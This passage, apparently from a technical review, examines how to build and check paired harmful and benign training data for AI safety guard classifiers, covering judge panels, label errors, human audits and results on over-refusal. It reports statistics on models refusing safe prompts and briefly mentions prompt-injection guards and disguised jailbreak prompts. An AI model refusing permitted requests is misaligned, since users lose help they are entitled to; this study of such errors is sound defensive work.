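| Check | What it catches | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed text | Empty, broken or looping text | Removes valid prompts that repeat words |
| Stray refusals | A model's refusal stored as an instruction | Misses unfamiliar languages; removes prompts that quote refusals |
| Duplicates | Repeated requests | Misses paraphrases; breaks up close pairs |
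| Label | Harmful items marked benign, and the reverse | Judges share a blind spot or react to single words |
| Closeness of the pair | Halves that have drifted onto different topics | Passes two harmful requests because they are alike |
| Reply | Refusals that help, and answers that refuse | Relies on stock phrases |
| Coverage by category | Topics that generation or filtering has thinned out | Hides repetition and harms missing from the list |

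### Broken text, stray refusals and duplicates

Weak models sometimes produce repetitive text in languages they handle poorly. *HaloGuard 1.0* found repetition in over 27% of one model's Yoruba output. Its filter drops a translation if fewer than 40% of the words are distinct or if any two-word sequence appears at least four times. It ignores texts of under eight words. The two-word limit suits short prompts, but a good long prompt can easily contain "of the" four times. Other rules catch outputs such as "N/A" and cases where the model translated its instructions instead of the prompt. These checks should run before the pipeline encodes or reformats any text, because a judge may not be able to read the result.

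The refusal filter in *HaloGuard 1.0* flags any text whose cosine similarity to one of its 16 standard refusals exceeds 0.72. In the paper's tests, refusals in various languages scored 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine prompts scored 0.40 to 0.61, so the threshold falls well between the two ranges. A reasonable user question such as "Why do you keep saying you can't help with that?" might still score high, so someone should read a sample of what the filter removes.

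*SingGuard-NSFA* checks for duplicates with MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much wording two texts share. The underlying measure is the number of elements the texts have in common divided by the number of distinct elements across the two. Real systems usually compare short sequences, but single words are enough to show the problem with comparing harmful items with benign ones. The harmful question "How can I hide goods from the shop staff?" and the benign question "How can I stop thieves hiding goods from the shop staff?" share 8 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.67.

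With a threshold of 0.6, a filter that compared every instruction with every other would break up this good pair, and it would still miss paraphrases that share few words. It would break up the closest pairs first, and these are the most useful. *SingGuard-NSFA* therefore removes near-duplicates within the risky set and within the benign set, but not across the two.

It is still worth checking whether exactly the same text appears in both the harmful and benign sets. If it does, at least one label is wrong, and deleting a copy at random may keep the mislabeled one. A program should send such items to the label check.

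### Judging the labels

Cui and colleagues had three models (GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) judge every rewritten prompt in OR-Bench. Each model explained its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the majority decided. According to the published error rates, the panel rejected 4% of safe prompts and passed 16% of toxic ones, while a human expert rejected 5.3% and passed 8%.

How clean the finished set is depends on these rates and on how many of the candidates were toxic. If t is the toxic share of the candidates, m the share of toxic prompts that the panel passes and f the share of safe prompts that it rejects, then the toxic share of the kept set is

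tm / [tm + (1 − t)(1 − f)].

If 100 of 1,000 candidates are toxic, the panel keeps 16 of them and 864 of the 900 safe ones, so 1.8% of the 880 kept prompts are toxic. If 300 are toxic, it keeps 48 toxic and 672 safe prompts, and the toxic share rises to 6.7%. Whether the panel is good enough therefore depends on how many toxic candidates the generator produces.

Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 10% of their candidates are toxic. However, the panel's error rates seem to come from only 100 randomly chosen prompts, since they fit 3 errors on 75 safe prompts and 4 on 25 toxic ones. If those 100 came from the unfiltered candidates, about a quarter of the candidates were toxic, and about 5% of the kept prompts are. Four errors in 25 are also compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three hired workers, one of the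 paper's authors and the panel, so the panel's own vote counted towards the labels it was scored against.

The judges sometimes flagged harmless prompts because of a single word. For example, they could flag a question about which stock-trading methods count as illegal because it contained "illegal". To recover such prompts, the team had a Mistral model without safety restrictions answer them, and returned a prompt to the set if the panel judged the answer safe. This corrects many keyword errors, but a weak model may give a safe answer to a harmful question only because it can't produce a dangerous one.

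The team left Claude 3 Opus off the panel because it labelled many more prompts toxic than the other models did. Claude agreed with Llama on 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%, while GPT-4 agreed with each of them on more than 80%. Claude may well have been too strict, but choosing judges because they agree also tends to select judges that make the same mistakes.

#### Shared blind spots

Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 10% of items. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

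3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of items. If all three fail on the same items, the majority is wrong on 10%, and two of the judges add nothing.

Real panels lie between these extremes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, the panel carries about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset in which a judge picks the better of two replies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, ρ was 0.60, so these three models from three companies were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their average accuracy was 71%, but the majority vote was right only 68% of the time. In the example with 10% errors, judges that act as one on 60% of items and independently on the rest would have this correlation, and their majority would be wrong on about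 7%.

Weaker judges can help if they make mistakes on different items from the other judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from about 2.0 to 3.1, and the panel's accuracy rose from 67% to 71%.

Wrong reference labels may inflate these correlations, because good judges will all seem to fail wherever the reference is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the result for their small open judges. But those judges make many errors themselves, so the test is weaker evidence about accurate judges.

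Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main dataset, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On each of the three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. These tasks contain many ambiguous items and don't involve safety, so the exact figures may not carry over.

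A judge can also share the generator's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model used as a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. This inflates scores most for models from the judge's own provider. If a generator treats the request about stealing from the shop next door as innocent, a judge from the same family may pass it.

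Choosing a different type of judge doesn't always solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a grading model of another type. The paper lists unwritten conventions as one possible cause. If the policy doesn't cover a case, every judge that reads the policy may make the same mistake, and the remedy is to rewrite the policy.

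Two models can be wrong about the same items, so agreement between them is a poor test of whether either is right. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which generates training data for agents, checked its judge by giving the same 100 items to a second model, and the two agreed on 91%. This suggests that the choice between those two judges matters little, but it doesn't show that their labels are correct. Testing that requires items whose labels people have decided independently.

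#### Discarding items when models disagree

*SingGuard-NSFA* filters items by comparing labels from different models. The generator writes each item to be either risky or benign. A Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters then reasons about the item and labels it, and the pipeline discards the item if this label differs from the intended one. Translated items go through the same check, which catches those whose meaning has changed. Finally, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters labels every remaining item again, and the pipeline discards any whose new label differs from the existing one.

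The final verifier is more capable than the annotator, but the two come from the same family and may make the same mistakes. Discarding every item on which models disagree may also remove many of the most useful pairs, because models probably disagree most about items near the edge of the policy. *DT-Guard* (2026), which relabelled 1.9 million existing safety examples and kept 58% of them, uses the labels "safe", "unsafe" and "borderline". A builder could similarly set doubtful items aside for people to decide.

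*SingGuard-NSFA* has seven models label each test item and discards the item as ambiguous unless at least four agree. But when all seven vote either "risky" or "benign", one side always has at least four votes, so the rule can remove an item only when votes are missing, and it keeps every four-to-three split. Requiring six of the seven votes would remove ambiguous items. Three of the seven judges are also Qwen models, and the guard that the test evaluates is built on a Qwen model too.

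#### Repairing items instead

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes six gates, two of which can repair items.

| Gate | What it does |
|---|---|
| Label consistency | Requires the verdict to match the content and the policy category |
| Operational boundary | Rejects or rewrites benign items that drift into practical help with harm |
| Refusal backstop | Removes refusals and disclaimers at every point where the pipeline saves text |
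| Minimum content | Drops empty, malformed or nearly meaningless prompts |
| Rewriting judge | Compares each item with the policy and rewrites one that has drifted |
| Audit log | Keeps rejected and rewritten items so that people can study the failures |

The builders also have a model write a justification for each label, and they flag any item whose label the model can't justify. This check is useful, though a capable model can often write a plausible defence of a wrong label.

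Rewriting items instead of deleting them keeps difficult subjects in the data. But a rewrite can change the wording of one half so much that the pair no longer matches, and if the judge mostly rewrites benign items, the judge's style becomes a cue to the label. The builders should therefore repeat the label and closeness checks on each repaired pair. They also use the log to find causes, and when one policy's benign items repeatedly drift into practical help, they treat this as a sign that the policy or its generation prompt is faulty.

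In the Amharic trial in *HaloGuard 1.0*, the model that checks translations wrongly rejected 29 of 30. Thirty items were enough to reveal the fault, because this result rules out a false rejection rate much below 80%. With that check switched off, the builders rely on the filters that catch refusals and repetition, neither of which detects whether a translation has softened the request.

Before using a judge in a new language or category, a builder should test it on a few dozen items that people have already checked. The set should include some deliberate errors, because a judge that accepts everything would pass a test containing only good items.

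### Pairs, replies and coverage

By this point, each item has the right label on its own, but the two halves of a pair may still not belong together. A similarity score can find pairs whose halves are about different topics, but it doesn't show whether the purpose has changed, so a judge should then read both halves and name the difference between them. This comparison should come after the label check, because a judge that sees a mildly harmful request next to a blatant one may call the milder one benign.

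When the halves are checked separately, a pair is lost if either half fails, so pairs fail more often than single items. If 85% of the harmful items and 85% of the benign ones pass, and the failures are independent, both halves pass in only about 72% of pairs (0.85 × 0.85). Regenerating the failed half takes less work than starting the pair again.

The reply check covers harmful help in the replies to harmful instructions, and refusals, mistakes and gaps in the replies to benign ones. Matching stock phrases finds refusals quickly, but it misses some and mislabels some helpful answers as refusals. On a sample of replies from one version of GPT-3.5, Cui and colleagues counted 34.7% as refusals by keyword and 40.2% with GPT-4 as judge. Their list of refusal openings includes "I understand" and "While it is", which can begin a helpful answer.

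A quality score can add information about accuracy and completeness. *MiST* (2026), which generates cybersecurity conversations, has a model give six scores for qualities such as factuality and relevance, plus an overall score out of ten, and drops anything below eight overall. For safety data, an overall score is risky on its own, because a fluent and accurate answer to a thief's question might score well. There should be a separate pass-or-fail check for whether the reply fits the policy.

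The coverage check comes last because every earlier filter can shrink a category. *HaloGuard 1.0* counts the records in each subcategory, and also by form of request, level of detail and type of answer, so that the builders can regenerate what is scarce. Builders should compare these counts with those from before filtering. If 90% of shoplifting prompts pass but only 30% of prompts about receipt fraud do, the judge or the policy may be at fault. A category with enough records can still consist of the same few requests in different words, and no count will reveal a harm that the policy omits. Filtering can also introduce new cues to the label, so builders should rerun the word-count baselines at this stage.

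### What a fuller pipeline added in one comparison

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested whether a more careful generation process leads to a better guard. At JPMorgan Chase, they trained small guards for two of the bank's tools. One looks for prompt injection in a search tool for financial reports, and the other for off-topic questions to a cash management chatbot.

Their generator writes unsafe queries from real, harmless ones and a description of what the guard should catch. Another model, the discriminator, receives a real query and a generated one, predicts which is which and outputs an explanation. An optimiser uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's prompt, and the cycle repeats until the queries stop improving or the number of runs reaches a set limit. For comparison, the team also generated the same amount of data in a single pass.

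The tests use only real queries labelled by people, 200 for the off-topic guard and 581 for the other guard. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe queries. The column for a guard that labels every query safe can be calculated from the shares of safe and unsafe queries in the tests.

| Guard and measure | Always "safe" | One-pass data | Full-pipeline data |
|---|---|---|---|
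| Off-topic, macro F1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Off-topic, accuracy | 77% | 73% | 76% |
| Prompt injection, macro F1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection, accuracy | 80% | 92% | 95% |

The full pipeline did better on both tasks. On off-topic questions, one-pass data was hardly better than no guard by macro F1. The full pipeline's gain there was large, but its accuracy was still slightly below that of always answering "safe".

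This may be because all the safe training queries were real and all the unsafe ones were generated, so a guard could learn to recognise generated text instead of off-topic questions. The full pipeline weakens this cue by making the generated queries look real, though matched pairs from one generator might have avoided much of the problem. The comparison is therefore good evidence that realistic data matters, but it doesn't measure the value of checking labels, since the discriminator never checks whether a query breaks the rule.

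### Human audits

People should read a sample of the items that pass every automatic check. If n randomly chosen items contain no errors, the highest error rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For n = 300, p is almost exactly 1%. If the reviewers find three errors in the 300, the limit rises to about 2.6%. These limits assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they miss one in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 only shows that the rate is below about 1.25%.

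The limit applies to the dataset as a whole. If weapons requests make up 2% of the data, a random sample of 300 will contain about six, and even if ten sampled items from a category contain no errors, the category's error rate could be as high as 26%. Builders therefore need extra samples from small, dangerous or doubtful categories. To estimate the overall error rate from these samples, they multiply each category's rate by its share of the dataset and add the results. Sampling only one item from each family also helps, because translations and reworded copies tend to repeat the same mistake.

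At least two people should label each sampled item without seeing its current label or the other person's answer. Their raw agreement can be misleading when most items are fine. If each reviewer approves 95% of items, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Reviewers can agree on 93% of items and still have a κ of only 0.26, which means they hardly agree on which items are bad. The cause is often an unclear policy, which a third reviewer who breaks ties will not fix.

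Reviewers also need to know the subject. In the OR-Bench experiment, the model panel beat all three hired workers, and Cui and colleagues think the workers lacked the knowledge to judge some prompts. But a reviewer who finds more faults isn't necessarily more accurate. *Dual Optimal* (2026) reports an audit of a sample of its accepted training data by an outside model and a graduate student. The model found one type of fault in 5.6% of items and the student found it in 2.4%. For a second type, the rates were 7.4% and 3.5%. The paper treats the student's figures as more reliable because the model's were higher on every criterion, but that pattern would also appear if the student had overlooked errors. Deciding which reviewer was right would require a closer look at the items on which they differed.

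### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

The finished guard's score also depends on how accurate the test's labels are. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard disagreed with the English benchmarks. It judged the benchmark wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the guard wrong in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided.

Nearly all the benchmark's errors were safe prompts labelled harmful. Of the prompts that the benchmark labelled harmful and the guard passed, 77% were mislabelled, including "Tell me a joke about men", compared with 3% of those that the benchmark labelled safe and the guard flagged. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller guard's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

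This doesn't mean that half the labels in the benchmarks are wrong, because the cases a good model fails contain an unusually high share of label errors, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) describes for image tests. If the guard missed 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful and 77% of those misses were label errors, about 7% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong, plus any wrong labels the guard agreed with.

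The same selection effect may give a difficult over-refusal test a higher share of toxic prompts than the set it comes from. Cui and colleagues built a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts from those that at least three leading models refused. Suppose 1.8% of the full set is toxic, and that 60% of the toxic prompts but only 2% of the safe ones are refused by at least three models. Toxic prompts would then make up 35% of the hard subset. The real rates are unknown, but the team warns that the subset may include toxic or debatable prompts.

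Label errors can also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from older tests in newer ones built on them, sometimes in many variants. PolyGuardPrompts, the multilingual test used for HaloGuard, is partly translated from WildGuardMix, so one wrong English label could reappear in up to 16 other languages.

#### When developers regrade their own errors

The reviewers in *HaloGuard 1.0* applied the same constitution that had generated the guard's training data. A different policy might count some of the "mislabelled" prompts as harmful. They also reviewed only the guard's failures, so the review could only raise the guard's score.

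Suppose a benchmark labels 1,000 prompts harmful, but 100 of them are safe. A guard misses 90 of the 900 harmful prompts, passes 50 of the safe ones and flags the other 50. The benchmark counts 140 misses. If the developer reviews only those, the 50 safe prompts that the guard passed become correct answers, and the false negative rate falls from 14% to 9.5% (90 out of 950), close to the true rate of 10%. But the 50 safe prompts that the guard flagged still count as successes, although they are false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures conservative because doubtful and unreviewed cases still count as errors. A review of this type can easily be too generous about over-refusal.

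*GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of its guard's apparent errors to ambiguous or wrong labels. Its examples include prompts about planned theft and covert poisoning that the guard flagged but a benchmark labeled safe. Because two projects found label errors, the errors are more likely to be real, but each developer looked for them among its own guard's apparent errors.

Medical researchers know the problem from discrepant testing, in which they retest only the samples where a new test and the reference disagree. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives this practice as an example of how bias enters a study. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* retested such samples but did not use the results to recalculate the panel's performance.

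*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a way to correct a benchmark. Several models flag the labels that their outputs most strongly contradict, and independent experts then decide each case by a rule fixed in advance, which requires two of three votes. The paper also suggests checking a random sample of unflagged items, which would reveal errors that the models share with the benchmark. When the benchmark is used to test a guard, the experts should apply the benchmark's policy without seeing the guard's verdict, and the developer should publish the uncorrected score as the main result with the corrected one beside it.

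## What paired data does to the trained model

Matched benign instructions take extra work to generate, check and repair. This work is worthwhile only if training on them teaches a model to separate harmful from benign requests better than training on the same number of other benign prompts. Few published experiments test this directly, though several come close.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test trains one base model several times, on the same number of examples and for the same number of steps, and changes only the benign prompts. These are general instructions in one run, independently written questions on the same topics as the harmful prompts in another, and matched counterparts in a third. If the model trained on counterparts does better than the one trained on independent questions, the matching itself helps. A comparison with a model trained on neither can't show this, because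 any benign data on the same topics might have worked as well. The replies to the benign prompts should come from the same source in every run, and each run should be repeated with different random seeds.

A test of the trained model has to include both harmful and benign prompts. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on refusals alone, the model gave almost no unsafe replies on three general benchmarks, but it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts.

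A measure from signal detection theory combines the two scores. If H is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and F is the share of benign ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that simply becomes more willing to answer lowers both H and F, and d′ stays roughly the same. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of prompt better. The measure assumes that the tendency to refuse follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds, so it is only a rough guide.

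### Results near the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues come closest to running the test for refusal training. They measured refusals on 1,539 pairs of political prompts held out from training. In each pair, one prompt asks for information about an event or institution and the other asks for persuasion or propaganda about it. The table compares models trained with and without benign counterparts. The second model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

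| Model and training | Harmful halves refused | Benign halves refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes, without counterparts | 91.88% | 32.94% | 1.84 |
| Qwen3-8B, 4 passes, with counterparts | 87.72% | 4.16% | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes, without counterparts | 90.6% | 53.0% | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 passes, with counterparts | 87.8% | 4.6% | 2.85 |
| R1-Distill, 12 passes, without counterparts | 85.3% | 82.0% | 0.13 |
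| R1-Distill, 12 passes, with counterparts | 81.0% | 28.7% | 1.44 |

In the four-pass comparison, the counterparts led the model to answer 443 more of the benign prompts and 64 more of the harmful ones. Greater willingness to answer can't explain this difference, because if d′ had stayed at 1.84, cutting benign refusals to 4.16% would have cut harmful refusals to about 54%. R1-Distill without counterparts is the clearest case of a model learning the topic instead of the purpose, since it refused harmful and benign prompts almost equally often.

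The effect didn't require a counterpart for every harmful prompt. The 12-pass runs used 5,000 counterparts and 40,293 harmful prompts, or about one for every eight.

These runs are still not a fair test. The models with counterparts had about 11% more training data in the 12-pass comparisons, and no run replaced the counterparts with 5,000 independent political questions. The benefit may therefore come partly from having any benign political prompts at all. The evidence also covers one topic and mostly one model, and WildGuard both filtered much of the training data and scored the results.

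The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Changing the random seed moved the refusal rate on benign halves by at most 6.5 percentage points, while training on the counterparts lowered it by 29 to 53 points. On harmful halves, changing the seed moved the refusal rate by up to 3.1 points, and training on the counterparts lowered it by 2.8 to 4.4 points. That drop is small enough to doubt in any one comparison, but it appears in all three.

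A more serious worry is that the training and test pairs come from the same method. In both test pairs printed in the paper, the benign half is a question beginning with "What" and the harmful half is a command beginning with "Advocate" or "Write". If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could tell harmful instructions from benign ones by sentence form. Testing a baseline that uses only the first word of each instruction on the 1,539 pairs would show how much of the improvement could come from that cue.

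### What the counterparts left unchanged

Outside political topics, the counterparts had very little effect. In the 12-pass comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 33 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts both with and without them, while R1-Distill refused 45 without them and 48 with them. The share of unsafe replies on the three general benchmarks also barely changed, falling from 18.5% to 18.2% for Qwen3-8B and from 45.5% to 44.0% for R1-Distill.

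The 18.5% comes from runs that already included about 5,000 general benign prompts. A similar Qwen3-8B run without any benign data gave unsafe replies only about 0.2% of the time but refused 70% of XSTest's safe prompts. Much of the general safety that the model appeared to gain from political refusals was probably a general reluctance to answer, and ordinary helpful examples removed much of that reluctance. A builder who wants both broad safety and few false refusals therefore needs harmful examples from more than one topic.

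The same team made another dataset, FakeHarm, to reduce refusals of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. It has 11,955 prompts of 18 types, such as questions about shooting in a computer game or morphine in a chemistry course. Adding them to refusal-only training sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, ten of the 18 types closely follow XSTest's ten and supply about 75% of the prompts, so the training data already included the kinds of prompt used in the test.

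FakeHarm's effect on safety is less clear. According to the paper's main text, unsafe replies also fell, but according to the caption for the same results, they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, since a model that almost never gives an unsafe reply has little room to improve.

### The harmless half of a constitution

The best evidence that benign data matters for guards comes from Sharma and colleagues, who trained chemical weapons classifiers with and without synthetic data generated from the harmless part of their constitution. Both versions used the same pool of ordinary benign inputs and outputs. Adding the synthetic data improved robustness to attacks by over 40%.

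Harmless training examples help a guard model catch attacks because they affect where builders can set the threshold for flagging a prompt. If the model gives high scores to harmless questions about household chemicals, builders have to set the threshold high to limit false positives, and more attacks score below it. Better benign data lowers those scores, so builders can lower the threshold and catch more attacks at the same false positive rate.

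The team also removed one type of harmless data at a time:

- harmless chemistry, such as school lessons
- harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry
- harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as planning a bank robbery, which this guard should let through

Removing each type of data made the classifiers worse, especially the one that reads the model's output, and no type mattered most for both. Harmless chemistry is the closest to a matched counterpart, so the result suggests that harmless data similar to the harmful data is necessary but not sufficient. The result doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, because the harmless data comes from categories rather than one-to-one matches, and because removing data also made the training set smaller.

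Benign examples can also resemble harmful ones too closely. For their improved classifiers, Sharma and colleagues left out data from an automated attack generator because its "benign" examples were so close to the harmful categories that they added noise. A mislabeled near miss harms training more than a correctly labeled easy example does, because its label conflicts with those of similar examples.

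Even with the harmless constitution, the classifiers made some errors near the boundary. They flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder test for graduate students. Of 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% that the assistant would have answered, compared with 0.38% of general traffic. Larger classifiers with the same robustness made fewer of these errors, which suggests that some came from limited knowledge of chemistry rather than missing data.

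Classifiers trained on the same data also did better when they started from a model without any safety training than from a safety-trained assistant. The assistant may already have treated every discussion of explosives as harmful, for example, while the constitution restricted only chemical weapons. The paired data would then have to correct the assistant's existing boundary as well as teach the constitution's.

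#### What changed in the successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the same method for generating synthetic data, with a constitution covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and mostly changed the rest of the system. One classifier now reads each reply together with its prompt, and a probe on the assistant's internal activations flags exchanges for closer review. To train the probe, they replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from another classifier, but the original labels worked about as well. They used only about a quarter of the examples because adding more brought no improvement.

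The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month in which it ran without blocking anyone, far below the original system's 0.38%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training data, because when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073%. Much of the drop therefore came before the new architecture and may have resulted from new thresholds, updated data or different traffic. Two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%), but testers found serious weaknesses in them more often per attempt.

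Their training method solves a problem that paired replies create. A guard that monitors a reply as the assistant writes it must score it after each token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. If every token takes the label of its whole reply, the shared paragraph is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and the loss is lowest when the guard gives it a 50% chance of harm.

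Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the probe's score for harm, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. The shared paragraph gets a low score and hardly counts in the harmful example, so the probe can treat it as harmless without penalty. In the harmless example, a confident false alarm gets a large weight. Attacks succeeded least often with both the averaging and the weighting, and most often with neither. Even so, the paper lists synthetic data aimed at the decision boundary as future work, along with data closer to real traffic.

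### Two guards with good scores and no test of pairing

*HaloGuard 1.0* pairs its training data more thoroughly than the other guards do and has the best average F1 among the open guards in its comparison. The best competitor on average is PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual guard with seven billion parameters. Qwen3Guard-0.6B is the closest in size to the smaller HaloGuard.

| Benchmark | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B | PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B |
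|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.7 | 87.4 | 74.1 | 66.5 |
| Aegis | 86.7 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.9 | 89.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | 84.5 | 71.5 | 65.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 95.9 | 96.2 | 88.1 | 87.7 |
| Average | 90.9 | 92.1 | 87.0 | 84.7 |

SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on both. Excluding these two benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard averages 87.5 and PolyGuard-Qwen 82.1, and the lead grows from 3.9 points to about 5.5. Pairing should produce good performance on benign prompts, so the larger lead fits the builders' account. It could also have other explanations, including the anchors taken from the training portions of four of these benchmarks.

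No experiment in *HaloGuard 1.0* isolates the effect of pairing. The paper reports the effects of changing the balance of languages, but it doesn't include a model trained on independent benign prompts instead of paired ones. One training run of the smaller guard took eight hours on two H100 GPUs, so this comparison would have required little computing time next to the work of generating 1.26 million records.

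The reported scores also leave it unclear what the larger model gains. In one table, it has a false positive rate of 4.7% and a false negative rate of 7.7%, so it misses fewer harmful prompts than the smaller guard. In another, the rates are 3.5% and 9.6%, so it raises fewer false alarms instead. The report states both conclusions, in different places. Anyone choosing between the two models would need to measure both rates on their own prompts.

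*SingGuard-NSFA* compares training sets, but all of them consist of paired data. It trained each model on pairs written without seeds, on pairs written from seeds, and on both together. These are the F1 scores for user requests.

| Model | Test | Without seeds | From seeds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | Project's own | 94.55 | 93.20 | 94.88 |
| 0.8B | Outside sources | 87.71 | 87.64 | 88.55 |
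| 9B | Project's own | 96.70 | 96.58 | 96.95 |
| 9B | Outside sources | 90.23 | 91.37 | 91.29 |

Adding the seed-based set to the seed-free one nearly doubled the number of examples but raised F1 on the project's own test by only about 0.3 points. The paper concludes that the two sources complement each other. But on the outside test, the 4B and 9B models did slightly better when trained on the seed-based data alone. It is safer to conclude that once there are nearly half a million examples, adding more from the same generators helps little.

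This guard's design would make part of a pairing test easy. Its fast mode trains a small classifier for each area of risk on top of a frozen language model. A builder could retrain only those classifiers, replacing the hard negatives with the same number of general benign items. But the frozen model would already have learned from pairs, so a full test would have to retrain it too.

Xue and colleagues, working outside these projects, did compare matched prompts with ordinary ones. They found that 248 examples based on harmless versions of the harmful prompts reduced over-refusal much more than about 22,000 general examples, though some attacks then succeeded more often. Because the much smaller set had the larger effect, this is the strongest published sign that closeness to the harmful prompts matters. However, matched and general prompts also differ in topic, so independent benign questions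 on the same topics might work as well.

### How much of each kind

Early work on refusal training varied the amount of safety data more than its kind. Bianchi and colleagues (2024) found that a few hundred safety examples helped but that 2,000 led to marked over-refusal, so the main problem seemed to be finding the right amount. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang, Rao and colleagues, 2024) examined the mix of data instead. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has about 262,000 examples of four types: harmful and benign prompts, each either written plainly or disguised in the elaborate ways people use to get around safeguards. Tests that left out some types showed that all four contributed to a good balance between safety and over-refusal.

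Later projects have moved from broad types of safe prompt to benign counterparts for particular harmful requests. Their data mixtures vary widely.

| Training set | Harmful | Benign, near a boundary | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, largest safety set | 9% | None by design | 91% |
| López-Ávila and colleagues, with counterparts | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 35% | 48% | 17% |
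| *SingGuard-NSFA*, malicious code | 27% | 8% | 65% |

Over-refusal evidently doesn't depend only on the share of harmful prompts in the training data. With 9% harmful data and no benign counterparts, Bianchi and colleagues' model was overcautious on more than half of the XSTest prompts they tried. With 80% harmful data, Qwen3-8B refused 13.2% of XSTest's safe prompts and only 4.6% of the benign halves of the political pairs. The models and training methods differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of benign counterparts, but it does show that a model trained on a small share of harmful data can still over-refuse.

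Counting examples can misrepresent the balance between refusals and helpful answers in refusal training, because helpful answers are usually longer. López-Ávila and colleagues weight the two sides by their number of tokens. If each benign reply were ten times as long as a refusal, the 10,000 benign examples in their mixture would carry about 71% of the weight, although they are 20% of the examples. Shortening the refusals or lengthening the answers therefore changes the balance, even if the prompts stay the same.

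The ratio of harmful to benign data also shifts a guard's scores. If a prompt's features are equally common in the harmful and benign data, a well-calibrated classifier gives it a 50% chance of risk after balanced training but only 25% after training at one to three. *SingGuard-NSFA* allows at most three negatives for each risky item, and its actual ratios range from 1:1.48 to 1:3. All its classifiers use the same 50% cut-off, so some are stricter than others. A builder can correct that by setting a threshold for each classifier, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does for each of its labels. But a threshold can't make up for a kind of prompt missing from the training data, because the guard has no basis for scoring it correctly.

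*HaloGuard 1.0* planned a mixture of 35% harmful, 47% boundary and 18% ordinary benign data and came within a percentage point of each target. Neither it nor *SingGuard-NSFA* reports results for a different planned mixture. One can test this by holding the total fixed and training three versions, with half, the same and twice the number of counterparts, replacing ordinary benign prompts to make room. If errors near the boundary stop falling while false alarms on everyday prompts rise, there are too many counterparts. Sharma and colleagues used a more targeted method in early experiments. They found harmless subjects that one version of the classifier wrongly flagged, added those categories to the constitution and retrained, which reduced false positives.

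### Whether pairs fix only the cues they change

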